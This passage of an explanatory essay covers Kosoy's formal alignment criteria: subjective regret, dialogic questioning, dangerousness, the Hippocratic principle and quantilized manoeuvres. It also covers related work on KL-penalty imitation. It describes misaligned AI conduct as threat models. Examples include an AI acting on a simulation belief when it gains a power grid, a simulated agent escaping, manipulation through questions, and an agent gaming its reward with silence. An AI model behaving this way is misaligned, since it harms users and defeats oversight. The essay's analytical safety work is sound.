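An AI whose own prior gives B a 0.99 probability of working will see the test as a waste, because it values using B untested at 0.99 and testing first at 0.95. If B does work, the patient recovers, the doctor saves the cost of the test, and the AI has no regret by the older measure. Its subjective regret is still 0.65, because the doctor had no reason to expect this result and would not have chosen an AI that gambles like this.

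If we average the last two columns using the doctor's probabilities, we get her Bayesian regret, which is 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70 for the three policies. Each figure is 0.05 higher than the subjective regret because Bayesian regret also includes the loss due to ignorance that no policy can avoid.

For the same reason, traps no longer make low regret impossible. In the two-button problem, a user who is 90 per cent sure that A is the good button would want the AI to press A. An AI that presses A has no subjective regret, even if A turns out to be fatal. The guarantee covers every environment, but it is only as good as the user's beliefs. The AI also has to find out what she believes before it presses anything.

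### Asking the user

In Kosoy's protocol, *Dialogic Reinforcement Learning*, the AI learns about the user's values and beliefs by asking the user questions in a formal language. The language can describe everything in the AI's model of the world, including actions, observations, rewards, possible ways of manipulating the user, and the conversation itself. The AI can ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity.

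Nobody could read these formal questions unaided, since one about a patient's recovery might be a long expression about sensor readings. The AI therefore attaches a plain-language annotation, such as "How likely is it that the fever will be gone three days after the patient takes drug A?" The user first judges whether the annotation explains the formal question properly, then answers the question if she can. She and the AI gradually build a common language this way. Once they share the concept of a fever being gone, they can use it to define a successful treatment, and then a treatment that succeeds in most patients.

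The AI often doesn't need to know her exact beliefs. In the drug example, testing is the best policy whenever her probability for A lies between 5 and 95 per cent, so a rough answer is enough.

A sufficiently clever question might also manipulate the person who reads it. Kosoy's remedy is quantilization, which assumes that a useful question takes far less searching to find than a manipulative one. Suppose a trusted source produces random questions, of which one in a thousand is useful and one in a billion is manipulative. An AI that picks at random from the best-scoring thousandth makes any given question at most a thousand times more likely than the source does. The chance that a question is manipulative is then at most one in a million, and the risk over 10,000 questions is at most 1 per cent. To guard against misleading annotations, the AI would also have to argue against its own annotation,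 as in debate.

The AI's physical actions need separate protection. The AI starts with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and departs from that policy only as it learns which other actions are safe.

Kosoy wanted to assume as little as possible about the user's competence. If the user refuses to answer some questions, a weaker bound can compare the AI with an agent that knows only the answers she would give. If she contradicts herself, the AI explains the contradiction and asks her to resolve it, and if she changes her mind, her later answer counts. Before an irreversible step, the AI asks for a *committed* answer and describes the trade-offs of each possible answer. It asks as late as it can, so that she has time to think. She may still change her mind afterwards, but then the AI can promise only to make the best of the situation it has created.

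The user can also ask the AI questions, which creates another danger. If she asks about a possible future, a detailed answer may include something that would manipulate her. Kosoy considered limiting the length of the answers, or giving the AI enough prior knowledge of such dangers that it would censor its answer and tell her it had done so.

Kosoy did not prove a regret bound for the whole scheme. To start a theory of it, she proposed a much simpler game as a research problem. In each round, the AI either takes an action, which yields a reward and ends the game, or asks an annotated question. The question may return a number that reflects the user's beliefs, get no answer, or end the game immediately with reward 0. The AI should get close to the best reward according to the user's beliefs while asking few questions.

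Suppose the AI knows that the doctor gives one drug a probability of 0.7 but not which one, and that no test exists. A guess is worth 0.5 by her beliefs. If asking her has a 1 per cent chance of ending the game, asking first is worth 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69. Asking is better than guessing as long as the chance of ending the game is below two in seven.

One reader complained that the design has very many parts, and wanted a proof that it is the answer to a single formal question. Kosoy replied that most of the parts correspond to assumptions about the user: that she uses language (the dialogue), can be manipulated (the quantilization), and has limited access to her own knowledge and values (the committed answers). Kosoy doubted that these could all be reduced to a few simple assumptions without a theory that explained human civilisation at some level. This is a fair answer, but it means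 that a proof about the full protocol would rest on a model of human psychology, any part of which could be wrong.

### Users who change their minds

The definition of subjective regret assumes that the user has one set of beliefs, which she revises only when she gets evidence. But real users change their minds for no clear reason. Kosoy's fix treats the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with one player for every possible history of actions and observations. Each player has her own reward function and beliefs.

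Let V_h(π) be the utility that the player at history h expects if the AI follows policy π from then on. An *equilibrium* π* is a policy under which no player would gain by having the AI act differently at her own moment, given what it will do at all the others. The *Bellman error* of an action a at h is the value this player expects to lose if the AI takes a once and then returns to the equilibrium:

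$$B(h,a)\;=\;V_h(\pi^{*})\;-\;V_h(a\ \text{then}\ \pi^{*}).$$

The AI's regret is the sum of these errors over the moments that actually occur. If the user updates by Bayes' rule on what the AI observes, this sum equals ordinary subjective regret.

Suppose that on Monday the doctor thinks drug A is right with probability 0.7, no test is available, and the AI can treat the patient today or wait until Tuesday. If she expects to switch to B by then for no good reason, waiting is worth only 0.3 to her, and an AI that waits makes a Bellman error of 0.4. If she expects to think the case through overnight and be right with probability 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9, and an AI that treats the patient at once makes an error of 0.2. The AI therefore waits exactly when she expects the extra time to improve her choice, and it no longer needs a separate rule about committed answers.

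The same applies when the AI predicts the doctor's future opinions instead of waiting for them. In some of the futures it considers, a hostile AI may have taken over and be producing her answers. Her present beliefs already include this possibility, and they determine how much the AI trusts the prediction.

The scheme also distinguishes two ways a user's values may seem to change. She may learn more about what she wanted all along, which the equilibrium encourages, or her reward function itself may change, which the equilibrium discourages. An AI therefore gains nothing by making her easier to please, because her earlier self, as a separate player, judges the change by her own reward function.

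A sum of Bellman errors can nevertheless be zero while the user does badly. Consider someone who dislikes injections and counts everything after today at half its value. A vaccination causes her 1 unit of discomfort on the day and brings 1.5 units of benefit later. Being vaccinated today is worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 to her, so she would rather never be vaccinated than have it done today. Being vaccinated tomorrow is worth half of −1 + 1.5, or 0.25, so she would like it done tomorrow. The next day she again wants to wait a day. In the only equilibrium, the AI never vaccinates her and has no regret, although every day she would have liked to be vaccinated the next day. The AI can help only if it has some way to commit her in advance.

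Inconsistent users face a different problem if the system infers their wishes only from behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people on a media platform as having a rational part, which decides whether to open something, and an impulsive part, which decides how long to stay. The algorithm tends to misinterpret long visits as approval. The rational part can correct this by refusing some content, but only if it plans far enough ahead. Users who plan beyond a critical horizon align the algorithm with their interests, while the rest are steered towards the algorithm's objective. This horizon can be long, but Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes effort, such as an extra click, can shorten it considerably. This somewhat supports Kosoy's decision to give the user a channel for saying what she wants.

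A subjective regret bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model. Kosoy therefore added a second condition that limits how dangerous the AI can be.

### Criterion A

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy restated the definition as *Criterion A*, under which an AI is aligned to the extent that it maximises the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's own beliefs. She argues that someone with a utility function and beliefs who is choosing which AI to run can't rationally prefer any other kind, because by their own estimate no other AI would do better.

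The criterion has two parts. *Axiological alignment* means that the AI has the user's values, and *epistemic alignment* means that it starts from the user's beliefs. The AI that gives drug B untested fails only the second part. Paul Christiano's definition would count it as aligned, because his definition concerns an assistant's motives and not its knowledge. Kosoy's definition is stricter because it also includes beliefs.

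Researchers worry about *inner misalignment*, in which training produces an agent with harmful aims inside the AI's model of the world. In learning theory, a model of the world is a hypothesis, and an AI whose starting beliefs differ too much from the user's may settle on a hypothesis the user would never have accepted. Christiano described a case in which the AI comes to believe it is living in a simulation run by beings who want to influence what it does.

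Ordinary learning may not correct such a belief. The AI might start out 99 per cent sure that it is in the simulation, while its user puts the chance at one in a million. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until the day the AI gains control of a power grid. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they predict different things, so after ten years the AI is still 99 per cent sure. When it gains control of the grid, it does what it thinks the simulators will reward. If it could undo the damage, it would learn from the result and lose little. As Kosoy notes, differences between priors matter when there are traps, but not in an environment where everything can be learned safely.

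In her second example, the AI is certain from the start that running a program can never have side effects. It may then simulate a hostile agent, which exploits a flaw in the computer and escapes. The AI could not have learned of this danger from any later observation, because it had already ruled it out.

Kosoy's 2023 plan for meeting Criterion A, *Physicalist Superimitation*, relies less on conversation. Under each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would work out which computations are agents and which of these agents is the user. It would recognise her because, early on, she sees nearly everything it does and it sees much of what she does. It would then infer her utility function from her policy by scoring goals on simplicity and performance, as Kosoy proposed in answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. It would consider only her past, so it would have no reason to change her to make her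 easier to satisfy.

This plan is informal. The part about beliefs depends on a conjecture that two agents in the same universe will have similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Kosoy points out that this is false for agents like AIXI, which describe the world from their own point of view. A very powerful AI has more reason than its user to suspect that it is being simulated, since a simulator would gain more by deceiving it. Her plan therefore uses agents that describe the universe without giving themselves a special place in it, but it is unclear whether people reason like that. The first version of this theory also couldn't represent a wish that some computation not take place, such as the simulation of a mind in pain. Kosoy later called this the framework's biggest problem by far and outlined a possible solution.

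### Does the user's ignorance limit the AI?

An AI that has to follow its user's beliefs might seem unable to know more than she does. If she is wrong about medicine, the AI apparently will be too.

Kosoy's answer is that the AI starts with the user's beliefs and then sees more evidence. Suppose the AI can read a trial report that the doctor has no time for, and she believes that such reports are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever drug works. By her own beliefs, following the report has an expected value of 0.99, which is higher than the value of running the test. If the report favours B, her probability for B would rise from 0.3 to about 0.98, so the AI should give B without testing first. That action had a subjective regret of 0.65 when the AI chose it based on its own prior, but it has none when the AI follows the report.

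Computation works much the same way. The doctor may believe that a simulation of the patient's metabolism is reliable without being able to run it. In Kosoy's framework, the user can have beliefs about what programs will output, and the AI can run those programs and use the results. The user doesn't have to check each step.

Part of the objection still holds, because the user's ignorance can limit what the AI achieves. Suppose there is no test and no report, and the AI has a hunch that B is the right drug. The doctor thinks its hunches are right 60 per cent of the time. On her beliefs A is still more likely than B, by 0.28 to 0.18, so an AI with no subjective regret gives A whatever its hunch. If its hunches are in fact right 99 per cent of the time, following them would cure 99 patients in a hundred, while giving everyone A cures about 70 if the doctor's original odds are accurate. Over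 many patients the AI could show her its record, and she would learn to trust its hunches. It can't do that when the decision comes only once and is irreversible. Most users would probably accept this limit, because in such cases they can't tell an AI with excellent hunches from an overconfident one.

### People without a fixed utility function

Criterion A refers to the user's utility function, and many critics deny that people have one. Behavioural economists have found that people make choices no single utility function would produce. Kosoy suspects that a good part of this research doesn't replicate, but her main reply is that people recognise such choices as mistakes. Someone who learns that an irrelevant number influenced her offer for a box of chocolates will usually want to correct the offer. This suggests that the inconsistency comes from limited time, limited information or noise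 rather than from her values.

She also argues that the objection is self-defeating when applied to alignment. Asking whether an AI is safe or good assumes that people have values to judge it by, and asking which AI to build assumes that people can choose according to those values. The assumption may be only approximately true. Similarly, astronomers use the sun's centre of mass without trouble, even though it isn't perfectly well defined because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

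*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a version of the objection that this reply doesn't fully answer. It argues that some human values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale ranks them, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. A patient choosing between a longer life with constant pain and a shorter one without it may find neither better. If the two were equal, one extra week of life would settle the choice, but it may well not. Pointing this out doesn't make her feel she has made a mistake, so Kosoy's test for irrationality doesn't apply.

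Regret is measured against a best policy, but for this patient there is only a set of policies that no other policy beats. One could give the AI several utility functions and require it to choose a policy that is best under at least one of them. Kosoy's dialogue protocol allows rewards that are known only to lie within some range. She is willing to give up expected utility if someone shows that a concrete problem can't be solved with it, and until then she prefers to develop the simpler theory. That is a reasonable research strategy, but a regret bound for a single utility function guarantees little for a person whose values one function can't represent.

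*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also points out that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. Criterion A doesn't either, so if a user wants to poison the neighbours, an AI with no subjective regret will help as well as it can. The paper proposes aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles. Under such a standard, a medical assistant would have to follow the norms of medicine as well as its user's wishes.

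### More than one person

Kosoy's 2023 plan assumes a single user and leaves groups for later. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, each a function that gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different priors and information, send one another messages, and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

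Nayebi proves that in the worst case no method of communication needs fewer than on the order of

$$M\,N^{2}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. This holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and no noise. Ten times as many objectives require ten times as much communication, and ten times as many agents require a hundred times as much.

By itself, this bound isn't alarming. Ignoring the constant factor, it is about 83 megabytes for 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, or 83 kilobytes per agent, the length of a long essay. With a million agents, each would have to contribute 83 megabytes, more than a hundred novels. No human participant could write that much, so agreement among very large groups would need representatives or a much shorter list of objectives.

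A second bound is far more demanding but covers fewer methods. It assumes that each bit of a message shifts the odds between states by at most a fixed factor, and that the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way. If D is the number of possible states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the priors are, the agents then need on the order of

$$M\,N^{2}\,\big(D\,\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

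bits. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states. Even for two agents and two such tasks, with ν = 0.1, the bound is about 10^30 bits. One human and one AI are enough to run into it, so it bears directly on epistemic alignment. An AI can't in general take over all of a person's beliefs about a complicated world through a conversation of this kind. It has to ask about the few things on which its decision depends, as with the doctor who only had to place drug A between 5 and 95 per cent.

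Nayebi also shows that agreement is possible. Ideal agents need at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For agents with limited computing power, who estimate one another's opinions by sampling, the proven upper bound on running time grows exponentially with D. In one example, where two such agents have a common prior and very loose tolerances, the bound is more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This bound applies to only one method, and a better one might be much faster. But if two priors differ only on an event with probability e^(−D), any method that uses this kind of sampling needs at least on the order of e^D samples to detect the difference. Rare disasters are such events, and Nayebi concludes that people should settle on a small set of shared values and concentrate their checks on the states where safety is at stake.

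In this model, all agents score the outcomes with the same functions and disagree only about what to expect. Two neighbours can agree on how loud a party will be, but one may want to dance and the other to sleep. More messages won't give them a shared utility function, and someone still has to decide how much each person's wishes count. Kosoy mentions *Nash bargaining* as one possible rule, though she uses it for an AI that is unsure who its user is. The rule compares each person's gains with what they would get without an agreement, and picks the outcome where the product of those gains is largest. If one plan gives the neighbours gains of 4 and 1 and another gives them 2 and 2.5, the rule picks the second because its product is 5 rather than 4, even though the first has a larger total.

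## Doing no worse than the user acting alone

A bound on subjective regret gives no guarantee for an AI that is too weak to model its user's beliefs, but such an AI may already be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, it might notice that the user usually approves of cheap plans, and carry out one that she would have refused. Kosoy worried about AIs in this middle range of ability.

She therefore added a second condition, which must hold even when the AI's model of the user is poor. This condition may rely on basic assumptions, for instance that some baseline policy is fairly safe and that people's beliefs don't change too fast. No AI could come close to the best policy on so little information, so the condition requires only that the AI not fail catastrophically.

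### Dangerousness

Kosoy compares the AI with a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing or leaving the user in charge. Let S be an event that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better AI. Imagine that either the baseline policy or the AI is in control until S happens, and that the best policy by the user's values and beliefs then takes over. The AI's *dangerousness* with respect to S is

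$$D_S\;=\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{baseline until }S,\text{ then best}]\;-\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{AI until }S,\text{ then best}].$$

If this quantity is zero or negative, running the AI until S is no worse than following the baseline. Kosoy wants the quantity to be low for every S.

The later takeover means that dangerousness includes lost opportunities. Suppose the pharmacist earns 100 a year when she runs the deliveries herself. The program permanently cancels courier B's contract, collects a refund every year, and earns 105. Over ten years it would earn 1,050 to her 1,000, so comparing their earnings alone shows no harm. Now suppose a better program takes over after one year, and it could earn 150 a year with courier B but only 110 without. If the pharmacist runs the deliveries for the first year, the ten-year total is 100 + 9 × 150 = 1,450. If the first program runs them, the total is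 105 + 9 × 110 = 1,095. The first program's dangerousness is the difference, 355.

For users who change their minds, Kosoy rewrites dangerousness as a sum of Bellman errors up to S, each calculated from the user's values and beliefs at that moment.

Kosoy thought such a bound might be achievable because the AI can test its predictions of the user's answers. If it correctly predicts all of 300 randomly chosen answers, it can be 95 per cent confident that it would get at least 99 per cent of such questions right. This holds whatever the user's beliefs are. The AI could then take only those actions that its tested predictions show to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. However, a random sample gives little evidence about rare questions, and the dangerous questions may be rare.

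Kosoy herself raised another difficulty. If the AI needs debate to protect the user from misleading questions, it has to know that no counterargument would change the user's answer. It can learn how the user answers a question, but no number of tests can establish that no convincing counterargument exists.

If a bound on dangerousness is possible, engineers could safely use algorithms that nobody understands. The AI would write a formal certificate of safety for each action it proposes, and a simple program would check the certificate. People would have to trust the checker, but not the AI.

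### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy later proposed a similar condition, the *Hippocratic principle*, which requires that the AI not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Suppose a user has such an AI and is deciding whether to run it or keep thinking about other designs. Thinking further is something the user would do alone, so the principle implies that running the AI is at least as good by the user's estimate.

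The formal version uses the delegation set-up, with the user as the advisor. A possible universe υ fixes the environment μ_υ, the policy π^u_υ that the user would follow on her own, and the value V_υ(T) that she would place on the situation when an event T occurs. T can be any event that is certain to happen sooner or later, such as the end of the year. With π^a for the AI's policy and ζ for its prior over universes, the principle requires for every T that

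$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\upsilon,\pi^u_\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\upsilon,\pi^a}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)^{+}\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small number and (x)⁺ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Because of the (·)⁺, the AI can't make up for a loss in one universe with a gain in another. Suppose there are two equally probable universes, and the user would achieve 0.5 in each. An AI that achieves 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other is better than she is by 0.1 on average, but the left-hand side is 0.05.

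The strictness of this condition depends on what counts as a separate universe. Suppose the doctor, who gives drug A a probability of 0.7 and drug B 0.3, would give A without testing if she acted alone, which is worth 0.70 to her. The AI tests first, which is worth 0.95. If we treat the drugs' effects as chance within a single universe, the AI does better than the doctor and the left-hand side is zero. If we treat "A works" and "B works" as two universes, the AI does 0.05 worse in the first, because testing has a small downside and the doctor would have given A anyway. The left-hand side is then 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so with an ε of 0.01 the condition would rule out a test that the doctor would want. Kosoy's informal statement, which refers to the user's expectations, fits the more permissive reading better.

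### Do-no-harm rules in medicine

The same choice arises in medicine. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a statistical definition of harm and illustrates it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rate is 80 per cent under either treatment, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived untreated.

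Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing the patient's actual outcome with the outcome under a default action, here no treatment, and counting only the cases in which the default would have been better. Under this definition, treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20 per cent of patients it kills would have survived without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

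An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between these treatments. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90 per cent but the benefit to symptoms by only 2 per cent. They also proved that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions and actual outcomes will lead to needlessly harmful choices after some change in the environment.

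Kosoy's formula averages over chance within each universe and then takes the positive part, whereas Richens and colleagues take the positive part for each outcome. If a patient's constitution varies by chance within a universe, both treatments satisfy the Hippocratic principle, since 80 per cent is better than 50, but if every possible constitution is a separate universe, treatment 2 fails for any ε below 0.1.

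The stricter reading also has a drawback, which Strzalecki (2026) shows with an example of two drugs in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*. The old drug saves 10 per cent of patients and the new one saves 20 per cent. A "Hippocratic" utility function weights a death that the new drug causes λ times as heavily as a life it saves. Suppose 5 per cent of patients would survive only with the old drug and 15 per cent only with the new one. If λ is greater than 3, the function favours the old drug, although the new one saves twice as many people. Ordinary trials don't reveal how many patients would survive only with the old drug. Given the two survival rates, the figure could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent, and which drug the function favours may depend on it.

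Strzalecki objects most strongly to the rule's dependence on history. If chemists had discovered the drugs in the opposite order, the same rule would favour the other drug. Even "no treatment" is not a clear default, because an untreated patient may still buy a drug over the counter.

The Hippocratic principle handles the last point well because it compares the AI with what the user would really do, including taking a drug on her own. It also limits the AI's choices without changing the utility function, so the AI still picks the best policy among those the principle allows. But if each patient's constitution is a separate universe, the principle forbids switching to the new drug for any ε below 0.05. Averaging within a universe avoids this result but ignores the difference between a treatment that kills some patients and one that merely fails to cure them.

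### Steering in short manoeuvres

Kosoy also outlined a protocol, *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*, meant to satisfy the principle. The user is working on a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against hostile AI. At every moment she reports a timeline, which gives her probabilities of succeeding and of failing by any later date if she carries on alone. The AI learns to predict what she does and what she reports. If her report becomes false because someone has deceived her or hacked the reporting channel, that counts as failing the task.

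The protocol repeats the following steps.

1. The AI considers what the user might do over a short period.
2. It chooses at random from the fraction of these courses of action that would lead to the best reports at the end of the period.
3. It carries out the chosen course and returns control to the user.
4. If her report has improved and she still expects no failure soon, the AI starts another manoeuvre.

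In step 2, the AI chooses by quantilization, which Kosoy also proposed as a guard against manipulative questions. If the AI chooses from a fraction q of the options, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. This follows from the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Suppose the user's own behaviour would lead to corruption in 1% of cases, and the AI picks at random from the best 20% of the courses the user might take. The risk of corruption is then at most 1% ÷ 20% = 5%. In the worst case, 1 of 100 equally likely courses is corrupt and has the best report, perhaps because the user has got drunk and become very optimistic. The AI picks one of the best 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the corrupt one.

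The AI doesn't know the 1 per cent figure directly, but it can use the user's timeline. Corruption counts as failure, so the chance of corruption in the coming week can't exceed the chance of failure that week. If her estimates are accurate and she reports a 1 per cent chance of failing this week, the bound follows. If she reports 1 per cent when the true chance is 10 per cent, the bound is 50 per cent.

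The manoeuvres have to be short because people mostly want help with hard tasks. Suppose that a user working alone to the end of a project would succeed in 10 per cent of cases, fail openly in 80, and end up with a false report of success in 10. If the AI chose from the best-looking 20 per cent of complete projects, half of those would have false reports. If each manoeuvre lasts only a week, a good report at the end of it is probably genuine, because even a user who expects to fail eventually usually doesn't expect to fail that week.

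The number of worthwhile manoeuvres is limited. If the user reports a 50 per cent chance of success and a manoeuvre has a 5 per cent risk of corrupting her, it is worth the risk only if her report afterwards averages more than 52.6 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.95) when she isn't corrupted. Her chances can't exceed 100 per cent, so at most 13 such manoeuvres in a row can each be worth the risk. If she would become corrupted only once in 10,000 weeks on her own, there is room for more than 1,300.

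Kosoy offered the protocol only to show that the principle is feasible. The AI she had in mind maximises the user's expected utility subject to that principle, and it may find something better than quantilization.

### Objections to the protocol

One critic pointed out that the AI can reach a goal only through situations that the user recognises as good. Chess programs beat people partly with moves that most people would consider bad. Under Kosoy's protocol, a chess program would repeatedly look for a position a few moves ahead that the user would judge favourable but would need luck to reach. Kosoy expected it to play much better than the user but worse than a program without the constraint, so a Hippocratic AI might lose to an unconstrained, hostile one. She thought a Hippocratic AI might still perform well enough. She added that users can have good reason to trust a move they don't understand,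 for example if they know it came from an exhaustive search.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less hopeful about limits of this kind, predicting that optimising less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to training that rewards an AI only for short-term results and adds human approval of its steps. As in Kosoy's protocol, the system plans only a short way ahead and people judge the state it has reached.

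A further objection is that repetition weakens the bound. A single choice from the best fifth makes any outcome at most 5 times as likely, but ten such choices in a row can make it 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, times as likely. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* feared that repeated quantilization would produce an unaligned intelligence that pursues its own purposes by picking human-like actions that serve them. Kosoy answered that the protocol gives the AI no long-term goal of its own, and that each manoeuvre aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of it. The commenter accepted this but observed that it relies heavily on the user's evaluations. If the user misjudges the same kind of situation every time, the manoeuvres will keep leading to it.

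An AI can also satisfy the Hippocratic principle by always delegating, but then it is useless. Michael Cohen and Hutter designed a cautious agent with the same problem. If they make it cautious enough that they are confident it is safe, it may always defer to its mentor. The Hippocratic principle therefore can't define a good assistant without a second requirement that makes the AI useful, such as low subjective regret. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Cohen, 2026) proves guarantees of both safety and usefulness for one agent, which has sublinear regret against its best mentor.

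### When the AI has only a model of the trusted person

The protocol uses the user's own policy as its baseline, but the AI has only a learned model of that policy. Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell showed in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can matter a great deal. They studied the *KL divergence*, a common penalty for straying too far from a chatbot's original model, which has learned to imitate human text. It measures roughly how much evidence an observer would gather that the new policy was acting rather than the original one. If the new policy always takes an action that the original model takes with probability p, the penalty is ln(1/p), which is about 10 for a probability of 1 in 22,000.

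If the chatbot stayed close to a person who never does some terrible thing, it would never do it either. But an imitator learns to give a reasonable probability to what the person does, and in a new situation it can't be sure enough to rule out everything she would never do.

The main theorem makes this precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. An ordinary hypothesis about how the pharmacist behaves has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until the first order from Iceland, then predicts that she will do whatever earns a near-maximal reward. If the variant's program is 100 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times that of the ordinary hypothesis. Both make the same predictions until an order comes from Iceland, so no amount of data before then changes this ratio.

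When the order arrives, a reward-seeking agent can begin to act as the variant predicts. Its total penalty is about 100 bits, however long it continues, because the imitator soon assigns this behaviour a high probability. Over a million actions, that is 0.0001 bits per action. More training data helps very little, because it makes the next unprecedented event only slightly longer to describe. The length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

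Choosing once from the best fifth allows about 2.3 bits, far too little for such a switch, but 44 manoeuvres together allow more than 100 bits. Kosoy's protocol would therefore need either few manoeuvres or an imitator that can rule out what the user would never do.

In an experiment with the open language model Mixtral, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation couldn't exceed 10 or 20 units. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The first silences used most of the allowed divergence, but they also made further silence likely under Mixtral, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5,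 another language model, compared pairs of conversations, it rated Mixtral's teaching better than that of the 20-unit agent 89 per cent of the time.

Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this, so the 10-unit agent had probably strayed further from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment supports part of the theory, namely that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still behave in a simple, unhuman way. The behaviour was bad but not catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test whether the most rewarding policies are generally simple.

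Their alternative is an imitator that asks for help, introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. As long as the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never overestimates the probability that the person will take an action. Staying close to this imitator therefore means staying at least as close to the real person. Kosoy's delegating agent uses a similar rule, acting alone only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking the action.

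The requests for help become rarer, and the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum, which still permits about 14,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator, and an agent that stays close to it gives up some superhuman performance.

### Ability and intention

Many researchers would object to all these criteria because the criteria depend on what an AI achieves, not on what it is trying to do. In 2018 Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. By this standard, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges. A regret bound therefore mixes ignorance with bad intentions, since either can make regret high.

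Christiano's supporters see a practical advantage in the separation. An AI that means well will make mistakes, but they think it is much less likely to cause human extinction, so researchers should work on intentions first. One of them compared the choice to picking a machine to report whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads or tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1 per cent chance of misreading each toss. Another never errs, but there is only an even chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. Someone who relies on the perfect machine, and guesses if it isn't ready, will be right 75 per cent of the time.

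The comparison assumes that the easy machine's errors are small and independent. Kosoy worries about large or correlated errors, such as those of an AI that sincerely believes it is in a simulation and therefore carries out an elaborate, irreversible plan. She also doubts that "trying" has a clear meaning for an algorithm. If a system infers a person's wishes with a bad model of human behaviour and arrives at a completely wrong goal, it could be described as trying to help the person but mistaken about what they want, or as pursuing something else. Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise, though he expected a more precise concept to lie behind it.

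Using dangerousness and subjective regret together answers part of the objection. Suppose again that the doctor, acting alone, would give drug A without testing it, and that S comes after the treatment, when nothing more can be done.

| What the AI does | Value by the doctor's beliefs | Subjective regret | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then gives the right drug | 0.95 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Always leaves the decision to her | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |
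| Gives B untested because it wrongly trusts B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Gives B untested because it wants to sell B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

An AI that is merely unhelpful has high regret but isn't dangerous. So Kosoy treats low dangerousness as the requirement for safety, and needs the regret bound only to show that the AI is also good at pursuing the user's goals. In practice this comes close to the priority that Christiano's supporters want, without referring to motives.

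The last two rows are identical, so neither criterion distinguishes an honest mistake from a hostile aim. This makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to anyone who has to predict what the AI will do in a situation the proof doesn't cover. The mistaken AI will probably change its treatment once it gets good evidence about the drugs, while the AI trying to sell B has no such reason to change.

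## Compared with impact measures

Nobody can calculate how dangerous an AI is without knowing what its user values and believes. Researchers use *impact measures* to try to limit harm without that knowledge. An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing what it can still reach or achieve in its environment.

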